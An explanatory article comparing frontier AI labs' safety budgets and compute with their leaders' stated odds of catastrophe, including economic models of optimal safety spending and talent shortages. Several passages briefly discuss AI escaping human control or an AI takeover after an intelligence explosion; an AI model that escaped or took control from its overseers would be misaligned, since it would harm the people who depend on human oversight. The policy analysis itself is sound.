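# Frontier AI labs' safety spending compared with their leaders' stated odds of catastrophe

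## What AI company leaders say about catastrophe and what their companies spend

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The five with the most computing power are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab; Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI lab; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which now belongs to SpaceX. Several of their leaders have publicly warned that AI could lead to disaster. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Some leaders have also estimated the probability of a catastrophe.

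The same companies pay for safety work. Their staff study how to make AI systems do what people intend, test models for dangerous abilities and build defences against misuse. Critics argue that this effort is far too small for the odds the leaders quote, and some doubt that the leaders mean what they say.

### The stated odds

Insiders call the probability that AI ends in disaster p(doom). Some use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios also reports that no scientific method exists for setting the odds.

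Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put a number on the risk from AI at least twice. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong. At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, he was asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated, and he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He gave a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well" (TechRadar, *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*).

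Later reports often credit Amodei with a range of 10 to 25 percent. That range seems to combine his two answers, which he gave two years apart and in different words. Journalists have also described the catastrophe more specifically than he did. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, and TechRadar wrote of a society-ending disaster. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei treats the risks as grave but calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

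Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has given no percentage. In an October 2025 interview he called the odds big enough to take seriously. On 23 September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent, according to a paraphrase in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). He endorsed neither figure. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying "We could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei gave no number at the same meeting. He said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole "if managed poorly", a condition he did not attach to his 25 percent estimate.

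Musk's figure is the hardest to trace. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he put the risk that AI could destroy the world as high as 20 percent, and two Axios articles from September 2026 repeat roughly that number without quoting him or giving the occasion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a February 2024 interview that the risk was above zero and worth careful research. In July 2026 he called for "urgent action" before the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but argued that the higher it climbs, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. Neither of the September 2026 Axios articles lists a figure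 for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

| Company | Leader | Odds | Event | Time span | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | September 2025 | Axios |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | No number | Losing control of the future to AI; AI concentrating power in too few hands | None given | September 2026 | Stanciuc |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | No number | Unspecified risks before AGI | Before AGI | July 2026 | TechRadar |
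| xAI | Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI destroys the world | None given | Reported June 2025 | Axios |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No number | None | None | None | None |

Two of the five leaders have given a number, and neither gave a time frame. The time frame matters when comparing these odds with budgets, because a 20 percent risk spread over a century calls for a different response this year than a 20 percent risk before 2030. The clearest recent estimate from inside a lab came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. This is his own view and should not be taken as Amodei's.

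### What the companies spend on compute

The largest cost of building AI is compute, the chip capacity that a company uses to train, test and run its models. The research group Epoch AI measures it by counting the AI chips that a company has running in data centres, weighted by how powerful each chip is. Because companies use different chips, Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common data-centre model) that would match them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

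| Lab | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI rests on good evidence, because the company has disclosed that the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in that time. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta own many chips that they also use for other things, such as serving cloud customers and choosing which posts and advertisements people see, and nobody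 outside the companies knows exactly how they divide them.

Labs use research compute to develop models and customer compute to run finished models for paying and free users. Research compute covers both the long final runs that train a new model and the experiments that come before them. Those experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. OpenAI split its total compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after using more for research in 2024.

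Labs can use some of the same chips for serving customers and for research. Anthropic has capped customer use at peak hours and schedules training around them, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the labs' models from their own data centres, where a lab may be unable to move chips from customers to research, as Epoch AI notes in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting this partner capacity would add roughly a quarter to OpenAI's total. Treating all of a lab's compute as available to safety teams therefore overstates how much they could use.

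Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate it would spend close to $40 billion a year, roughly ninety times the 2023 figure. OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly, tripling each year while Anthropic's quadruples, but from a higher base. Press reports put its cloud bill at $16 billion for 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

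Anthropic's December 2025 projections imply total spending of about $9.7 billion for that year, based on figures Epoch AI compiled from press reports. Roughly two-thirds of that, about $6.5 billion, went to cloud computing, which was a little over 40 percent of what OpenAI spent on it. Staff and everything else cost Anthropic much less.

Safety spending can be a small share of these totals and still be a large sum. One percent of Anthropic's current annual rate is about $400 million, nearly as much as the company's entire compute bill in 2023. A safety budget can also grow many times over and still shrink as a share. That share depends on which total is used. If half of a lab's compute serves customers and the other half goes to research, a safety team that uses 5 percent of all compute uses 10 percent of research compute. The percentages people cite, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent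 of the compute it had then secured and a 6 percent figure for Anthropic, refer to different totals.

### From spending to belief

Critics who set the odds beside the budgets usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Leaders of frontier labs state high odds of an AI catastrophe.
2. Odds that high would justify very large spending on safety.
3. Their companies spend little on safety.
4. So the leaders do not believe the odds, or cannot usefully spend more, or are not acting on what they believe.

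The reasoning resembles revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring what people want or believe from what they pay for. But the conclusion that leaders cannot usefully spend more undermines the claim that their odds justify large spending, because high odds are no reason to spend money that buys no extra safety. The argument works better as a puzzle about claims that cannot all be true, and the people who discuss it disagree about which to reject.

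The high odds that leaders state may not express beliefs firm enough to guide a budget. The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number when there are too many considerations to hold in one's head. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who has given odds of 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios observed that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. These doubts weaken the argument from stated odds to safety spending but do not defeat it. A leader who has no idea whether the risk is 2 percent or 40 percent still has a reason to spend on safety, and arguably on finding out how large the risk is.

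Others accept the odds but deny that they justify more spending. A calculation by the mathematician Timothy Gowers makes the case for spending look overwhelming. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or one-thousandth of the world's population of a little over eight billion. At an assumed value of $1 million per life, far below what American regulators use, those lives would be worth about $8 trillion. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the world will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years.

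The value of extra safety spending depends on how much it lowers the risk, and the size of the risk matters only through that reduction. Suppose a safety programme removes one hundredth of whatever risk exists. It saves about 20 million lives in expectation if the chance of extinction is 25 percent and about 800,000 if the chance is 1 percent, so the higher odds make it 25 times as valuable. But if the lab has already hired everyone able to do the work and more chips would sit idle, the programme removes no risk and is worth nothing at either level. People who think that talent and diminishing returns limit what money can buy are at least partly assuming this second case. The dispute with them is about what extra spending on safety research can achieve, not whether the leaders are sincere.

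One can also dispute the claim that the companies spend little on safety. Much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, and a lab that counts this work as safety will report a far larger share of spending than an outsider who leaves it out. Anyone who disputes the claim for this reason can accept the stated odds of catastrophe and the case for large safety spending, and still see no contradiction in the leaders' conduct.

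Those who say that spending is far too low for the odds accept all three premises and conclude that the leaders either do not believe their own numbers or are failing to act on them. Those who argue from competition also accept the premises, but they offer an explanation for the failure to act. When a company moves chips from model development to safety, only its own development slows, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the lower risk. A chief executive who sincerely believes the risk is 25 percent may therefore spend less on safety than that risk seems to require. Mills reports that some industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety because the incentives for speed are so much more lucrative.

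Speakers at the UN Security Council disagreed about how far competition excuses AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, said the companies admit catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions and claim to be locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Altman said that competition was no reason for rash decisions, and that OpenAI did not believe it was in a race that would force it to make them. If OpenAI is free to slow down, it is presumably also free to move chips to safety, so competition explains less of its budget.

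Altman's standard also doesn't depend on high odds of catastrophe. If even a 0.1 percent chance is unacceptable, the argument doesn't need its first premise and applies at any probability above zero. At the Council, though, he asked that companies not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. A leader who believes in the risk of catastrophe could follow that rule without increasing the safety budget. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who told Mills that he does not think AI can be scaled safely, wants the leading companies to stop using any of their computing power to improve models.

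The evidence about what the leaders believe therefore includes what they choose to build and release as well as what they spend. Amodei and Altman both told the Council that their companies would slow down if they recognised a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since the two men first called for slowing frontier AI development.

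## The case that the stated odds call for far more safety spending

Critics who want labs to spend more on safety can use the same calculation that governments use when they decide how much to pay for safer roads or cleaner air. The benefit of a safety measure is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the value of what the measure saves:

benefit = (probability without the spending − probability with it) × value of what it saves

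More safety spending is worthwhile as long as each additional dollar brings more than a dollar of benefit. The stated odds limit how much benefit is possible, because safety work can't remove more risk than there is. It could in principle remove up to 25 percentage points of risk if the odds of catastrophe are 25 percent, but at most one point if they are 1 percent.

### What one percentage point is worth

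The second term needs a dollar value for human lives. Economists derive one from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a one-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, meaning what a group will pay to have one fewer death among its members, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies routinely use figures of $10 million or more when they write safety rules.

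At $10 million per life, reducing 340 million Americans' risk of death by one percentage point would prevent 3.4 million deaths on average and be worth about $34 trillion, more than the roughly $29 trillion the American economy produces in a year. A reduction of a hundredth of a point would save 34,000 lives on average and be worth about $340 billion, more than eight times what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its current rate. These figures count only Americans, although an AI that killed everyone would also kill the other eight billion or so people.

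The method works well for a fall of a hundredth of a point but badly for a full point. A one-point fall is worth $100,000 to each American at this price, which is more than average GDP per person (about $85,000) or average consumption ($56,000 in 2023). People can't pay more than they have, and each further dollar is harder to give up. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about tiny risks, where the payment barely changes the rest of a person's life.

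The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming, as Jones does, that halving a person's consumption makes each dollar four times as valuable to them. Someone paying out of a single year's consumption would then give up at most 64 percent of it, or about $36,000, to escape a 1 percent risk of death. The national total would be about $12 trillion instead of $34 trillion. Spreading the payments over ten years would reduce the burden and raise the total to about $29 trillion. The $340 billion figure for a hundredth of a percentage point of risk hardly changes in either case.

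Extinction also differs from 340 million separate deaths. The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for their own survival, so it leaves out everyone not yet born and anything people care about beyond their own lives. Some philosophers, known as longtermists, think those omissions matter most, because the future could hold trillions of people. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on this view, because it implies that humanity should reduce the risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

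A last difficulty is that Amodei's 25 percent need not mean that everybody dies. If only two in five of the outcomes he has in mind would kill everyone, the risk of death is 10 percent. The other outcomes, such as a permanent loss of human control, would also do harm, but they have no standard monetary value.

### Jones's estimate of what a country should spend

Jones, an economist at Stanford, builds this reasoning into a model of the American economy. A typical person has a fixed income and splits it, over a period of ten years, between consumption and work that lowers the risk from AI. At the end of the period a catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen, and the survivors live out their lives. The best split is the one where the last dollar moved into risk reduction costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in chances of survival. Jones rearranges that condition into a short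 formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, δ (delta) is the risk, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, counted in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by $56,000 gives a V of about 180. η (eta) is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones picks 0.01 for η as a cautious figure and 1 percent for δ. Multiplying η, δ and V gives 1.8 percent of income.

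Jones's full model replaces the guess about effectiveness with the assumptions that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending one year's GDP removes half of that half, or a quarter of the total. He sets the risk with no spending at 1 percent, well below the median of 5 or 10 percent (depending on the question) in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers. He also gives no weight to future generations. With these values, he finds that a country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on AI risk every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

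He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting values) | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| Money can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93 |
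| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 |
| The catastrophe, if it comes, is 5 years away | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| It is 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| Future people count as much as one extra present-day population | 29.5 | 0.56 |

The best level of spending depends heavily on the size of the risk and on the share of it that money can remove. The best level falls if spending a year's GDP would remove only 20 percent of the removable risk, because each dollar achieves little. It also falls if spending that much would remove 80 percent, because the country can then remove most of the risk with less money.

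Jones also ran ten million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

Jones uses Covid-19 to make such large numbers believable. The disease killed 1.3 million Americans, and the country gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones reasons that if people will pay that much for a 0.3 percent risk, they should consider paying a comparable amount for a risk from AI that many experts think is at least as large. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

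A bigger weakness of the comparison is that nobody can observe whether a larger safety budget lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe. People who stayed at home in 2020 had good reason to think it cut infections, and they could watch the case numbers. The ratio of spending to risk also can't be applied to the odds that leaders quote, because a 25 percent risk would call for spending more than three times GDP in proportion to Covid-19.

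### An error in the units

Jones's headline shares are too high for a 1 percent risk, as his own table shows. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. With a life valued at 180 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.6 years of consumption. The model treats consumption and GDP as equal before any spending on risk, so the spending costs 1.58 years of income for a benefit worth 0.6.

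The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The equation credits people with ten years of spending when it works out how far the risk falls, but charges them for only one year when it works out what they give up. Safety spending therefore looks ten times as good a bargain as it is. (Solving the equation as Jones wrote it does return 15.8 percent, so the problem is in the set-up and not in the arithmetic.)

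Dividing the value of a life by ten fixes this. Because the equation multiplies the value of a life by the risk, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Each share in the table that assumes a ten-year period therefore applies to a risk ten times as high as the one Jones paired it with. The best spending is 8.3 percent of GDP a year for a 5 percent risk, 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk and 23.2 percent for a 20 percent risk. It is zero if the risk is below about 2.4 percent.

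This undoes Jones's claim, repeated in the abstract of the published chapter, that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. For risks between 0 and 2 percent, the draft's assumptions mostly lead to no spending at all once the units match. Jones wanted to show that even someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should spend heavily, but these assumptions don't support that.

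Critics of the labs have a stronger case, because the people they criticize state much higher odds. At 10 percent, the lower of the two figures Amodei gave in 2023, the corrected model still supports spending nearly 16 percent of American GDP, or about $4.6 trillion a year. That is about fifty times what OpenAI and Anthropic together would spend on compute in a year at their current rates. A small safety budget is defensible for someone who believes the odds are 1 percent, but much harder to defend for someone who believes they are 10 or 20 percent.

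Jones's calculation doesn't imply that a lab should spend any particular share of its own money on safety. He asks what a whole country should pay for a benefit the whole country shares, while a lab bears the full cost of its safety work and gets only a small part of the benefit. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, which would shift the cost to the country as a whole.

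### The shares that critics ask for

Critics who address the labs directly usually ask them to devote a percentage of their research budget or compute to safety. In the best-known demand, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

A third of a lab's research budget is much less than a third of its total spending. If OpenAI splits its $50 billion compute bill for 2026 evenly between research and customers, as it roughly did in 2025, a third of research compute would cost about $8 billion, or one-sixth of the total. "Ethical use" also covers issues such as discrimination and privacy, so a lab could meet part of the demand with work that does nothing to prevent extinction. The stated odds of catastrophe can't justify that part, though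 other reasons might.

The benefit formula gives an amount of money that depends on what the next dollar would achieve, not a fixed share such as a third. If a lab doubles its chips, a one-third rule doubles its safety compute whether or not there is twice as much useful work to do. The best defence of a fixed share is that the danger grows with the power of the models, so safety work should grow with the compute that makes them powerful. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a version of this into a model of a lab's compute, in which how fast safety researchers learn depends on their share of the compute and not on the amount. If that's right, a percentage is the correct thing to ask for. But if learning depends on the number of experiments, a growing lab could hold the percentage down and still learn faster every year.

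A newer proposal does give a reason for its number. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, asks labs to commit a quarter of their compute to safety once their models reach 205 on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of model capability, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and one forecast that ptd cites puts an AI better than top human experts at 210.

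The quarter comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of many nuclear plants, with a midpoint of 25 percent. The trigger of 205 points appears to come from comparing the cost of the worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, with that of what is arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. ptd puts these at $700 billion and $3 billion to $6 billion. It assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index, while admitting that this is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The strongest public model at the time was GPT-6 Astra. The 36 points from 169 to 205 amount to just over seven doublings, which multiplies the danger by about 147. Multiplying the cost of the Binance hack by the same factor gives between $440 billion and $880 billion, and Chernobyl's cost falls in the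 middle of that range.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. The 25 percent is a share of a plant's construction cost, and it pays mostly for equipment, such as containment buildings and emergency cooling, that engineers know how to make and that guards against accidents they understand. A quarter of a lab's compute would go mostly to research on unsolved problems. Regulators also set limits on how likely a nuclear accident may be, and engineers designed plants to meet them. The 25 percent share resulted from those designs and was not a target anyone chose. If concrete got cheaper and the rest of the plant did not, the share would fall, but the plant would be just as safe.

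If the comparison supports anything, it supports the regulators' approach, in which a plant must meet the safety standard before it opens, however much its owner has spent. Altman proposed a similar rule to the Security Council, that before training a model, a lab should make the case that humans can control it.

The proposal also doesn't account for the odds that leaders state. It is based on when AI might do as much damage as Chernobyl, or $700 billion. That is a small loss by the standards of the benefit formula, which puts about the same value on cutting every American's risk of death by 0.02 percentage points. A lab that took 25 percent odds of disaster seriously would have reached that point long before its models scored 205. ptd acknowledges that the proposal is modest, writing that asking for 25 percent so late "seems like a bad joke" compared with rival plans, but that companies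 might agree to it and it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

One of those rival plans looks different because it aims to slow AI down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs publish how they use their compute, with an independent auditor to check, and then move much of it out of capability research. In its example, a lab starts with 64 percent of its compute in capability research, 19 percent serving customers, 4 percent in other research, which includes safety, and 4 percent in safeguard classifiers, the models that watch a running system for misuse. After the change, capability research gets 19 percent, customers get 51 percent, and other research and safeguard classifiers get 11 percent each. Most of the compute that leaves capability research goes to customers, while other research, including safety, gains seven points. The plan's main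 benefit comes from the 45 points that are no longer used to make models more powerful.

### Whether spending lowers the risk

High odds of catastrophe justify more safety spending only if that spending can lower them. The critics' case therefore depends on an estimate of how much the next dollar would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured that.

Estimates of how much safety spending reduces the risk differ enormously. Jones's cautious guess is that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. His model gives a figure of about 0.2 percent in most of the cases in his table, and between 0.06 and 0.7 percent across all of them. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, which compares AI safety spending with military spending, says that a 10 percent rise in spending on AI risk cuts the risk by at least 5 percent, which is at least fifty times the effect in Jones's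 cautious guess. None of these numbers comes from data. Because the true effect is unknown, Jones tries almost the whole range, from a year's GDP removing none of the risk to a year's GDP removing 99 percent of the removable risk.

His results depend heavily on which value in that range is correct. He reports that if spending were five times less effective, the best amount to spend would be zero. With the units corrected and a risk of 10 percent, spending is not worthwhile if a full year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the half of the risk that can be removed.

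Jones may be too pessimistic about how much risk money can remove, though. He starts by assuming that $29 trillion, four times what Goldman Sachs expects the world to spend on scaling AI over five years, would remove only a quarter of the risk. If 1 percent of one year's GDP, around $290 billion, could instead remove half of the removable part, the corrected model would support spending about half a percent of GDP a year even at a risk of 1 percent. That is more than $150 billion, which exceeds OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills combined. Under Jones's starting assumption about how well the money works, the model supports no spending at the same risk.

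Gan's model shows more concretely how safety compute might lower the risk. It assumes a lab that starts with 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 45 percent on customers and 5 percent on safety. The lab takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate coding to one that beats the best human experts. Danger builds up with each month that a powerful model is in use and with each step the lab takes in training stronger ones. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that scales down all later danger, so safety compute used early protects more than the same amount used late.

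Gan then moves compute from customers to safety, mostly near the start, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have had over those 18 months. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if it started lower. Either way, the accumulated danger roughly halves. An eleven-point cut would be worth far more than the lost service, but the model can't be evidence that such a trade is available, because it assumes that safety compute produces knowledge and that knowledge reduces danger. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario built on judgments about risk, not as estimates.

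Critics can reply that safety spending is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so an extra billion dollars of safety spending is justified if it lowers the probability that they all die by three in ten million. For a leader who believes the odds are 25 percent, that is about one part in 850,000 of the risk. It's hard to be sure that a billion dollars of competent research would achieve less than that. A leader who refuses to spend it must think that more safety work is close to useless, or must put the company's interests ahead of the public's.

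But a test this easy to pass can't be used to separate good safety work from bad. Almost any project described as safety work might lower the odds by three in ten million, and nobody could detect such a small change. Some projects might raise the odds by as much, since research that makes models more reliable can also make them more powerful. The threshold is a good reason to look hard for useful work, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular billion dollars would be well spent.

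A lab that runs out of useful safety research can still lower the risk by using less compute to make models more powerful. Larsen and Dean's plan therefore doesn't depend on the extra research being good. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, by about a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to put a more durable policy in place.

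## The case that talent and diminishing returns limit what money can buy

A lab leader can believe the odds of catastrophe are high and still think the safety budget is about right, if the marginal return on safety spending (the reduction in risk from the next dollar, chip or researcher) is close to zero. People who defend the labs' budgets this way usually argue that few people can do good safety research and that money can't quickly produce more of them.

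### A budget that barely responds to the odds

Suppose a catastrophe would cost V dollars and has probability p if nobody works on safety. Spending S dollars lowers the probability to p × exp(−S/k), a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. The constant k sets the pace. Every k dollars removes about 63 percent of the risk that remains, so the first k dollars do far more good than the fifth. The best budget is the one that minimises spending plus expected loss:

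total cost = S + V × p × exp(−S/k)

One more dollar lowers the expected loss by (pV/k) × exp(−S/k) dollars. Setting that equal to one dollar and solving for S gives:

S = k × ln(pV/k)

The best budget grows only with the logarithm of the odds. If V is $1 trillion and k is $1 billion, it is about $3.0 billion at odds of 2 percent, $4.8 billion at 12.5 percent and $5.5 billion at 25 percent, so it less than doubles when the odds rise 12.5-fold.

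Nobody has measured k, and the $1 billion is an invented figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. Jones uses a similar curve, and his starting assumptions amount to a k of about 1.4 years of American GDP, or $42 trillion. The choice matters a great deal, as the results for other values show (V stays at $1 trillion):

| k | Best spending at 2% odds | At 12.5% | At 25% | Risk left, starting from 25% |
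|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $76 million | $94 million | $101 million | 0.001% |
| $1 billion | $3.0 billion | $4.8 billion | $5.5 billion | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | $6.9 billion | $25 billion | $32 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | $0 | $22 billion | $92 billion | 10% |
| $300 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 | 25% |

The best amount to spend stays about the same across different odds of catastrophe only when safety is cheap. When k is $100 billion, it can be either nothing or $92 billion, depending on the odds. Jones's results are also sensitive to the odds, since doubling the risk in his table from 0.5 to 1 percent nearly doubles the best amount to spend.

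So the model can explain why spending varies little with the odds, but not why spending is low. In the model, a small budget is best only if a small sum removes nearly all of the risk, or if money reduces the risk so little that hardly any spending is worthwhile. Someone who still quotes 25 percent can't easily believe that a small sum would remove nearly all of the risk. The quoted odds presumably allow for the safety work the leader expects to happen, and if the risk is still 25 percent after that work, the next dollar pays for itself unless k is above $250 billion. That threshold assumes a loss of $1 trillion. For the $3.4 quadrillion at stake if every American died, k would have to exceed $850 trillion.

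The argument from talent requires a ceiling on useful spending, which the formula lacks. Suppose the world's safety researchers could put only $500 million a year to good use and every further dollar were wasted. With a k of $1 billion, the best budget would be $500 million whether the odds of catastrophe were 2 percent or 25 percent. A low budget that didn't rise with the odds would then be consistent with a leader being sincere about them. Whether such a ceiling exists depends on who can do the work.

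### Who can do the work

John Teichman's talent report for MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, draws on 23 interviews from the last quarter of 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, safety companies and government bodies. He found that the main shortage is of senior people who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, even where an organisation has the money to hire. So employers look for people who need almost no supervision. Because a bad hire wastes scarce senior time, they trust a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

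AI safety has no shortage of junior candidates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the published evidence, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in the field this year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and many take fewer people than they have room for.

When programmes reject thousands of applicants and still have empty places, it could be because most applicants aren't good enough or because the programmes can't tell which ones are. Some programmes receive thousands of applications per round, so reviewers have little time for each. According to the review, even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. Some of the rejected applicants would probably have done as well as those who got in. A programme could find them by admitting more people and watching how they work,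 but that takes mentors, which the field is short of.

Some of the gaps are outside research. Organisations struggle to find experienced heads of operations, and without one they may be unable to hire researchers they could otherwise afford. Openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. In one analysis that the review cites, nearly half of the lab positions on the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours called for information security skills, yet very few programmes train people in AI security.

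This evidence is weaker than it looks. Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and MATS is a training programme, so it has an interest in finding that the field needs better training. Both sources also mostly describe the whole field, including nonprofits. A frontier lab can ease its own shortage by hiring senior people from a nonprofit or a rival, even though this adds no one to the field, so a talent shortage that limits the whole field may not limit an individual lab.

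### People, ideas or chips

Teichman's interviews suggest that in late 2025 organisations had more ideas than people to work on them. Technical teams mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an established research programme. Most expected that within two years AI would take over the routine work and people who can open up new lines of research would become more valuable. They already struggled to hire people with what they call research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and scope a project without constant guidance.

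He found that some larger, well-established organisations had internal headcount rules that kept them from growing when they clearly had the capacity to. This doesn't fit the talent explanation, because managers set such limits and can lift them.

There is also some evidence of a chip shortage, since OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had requests for compute refused. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how it divides its compute. According to IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Anthropic added, however, that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute doesn't measure the whole safety effort.

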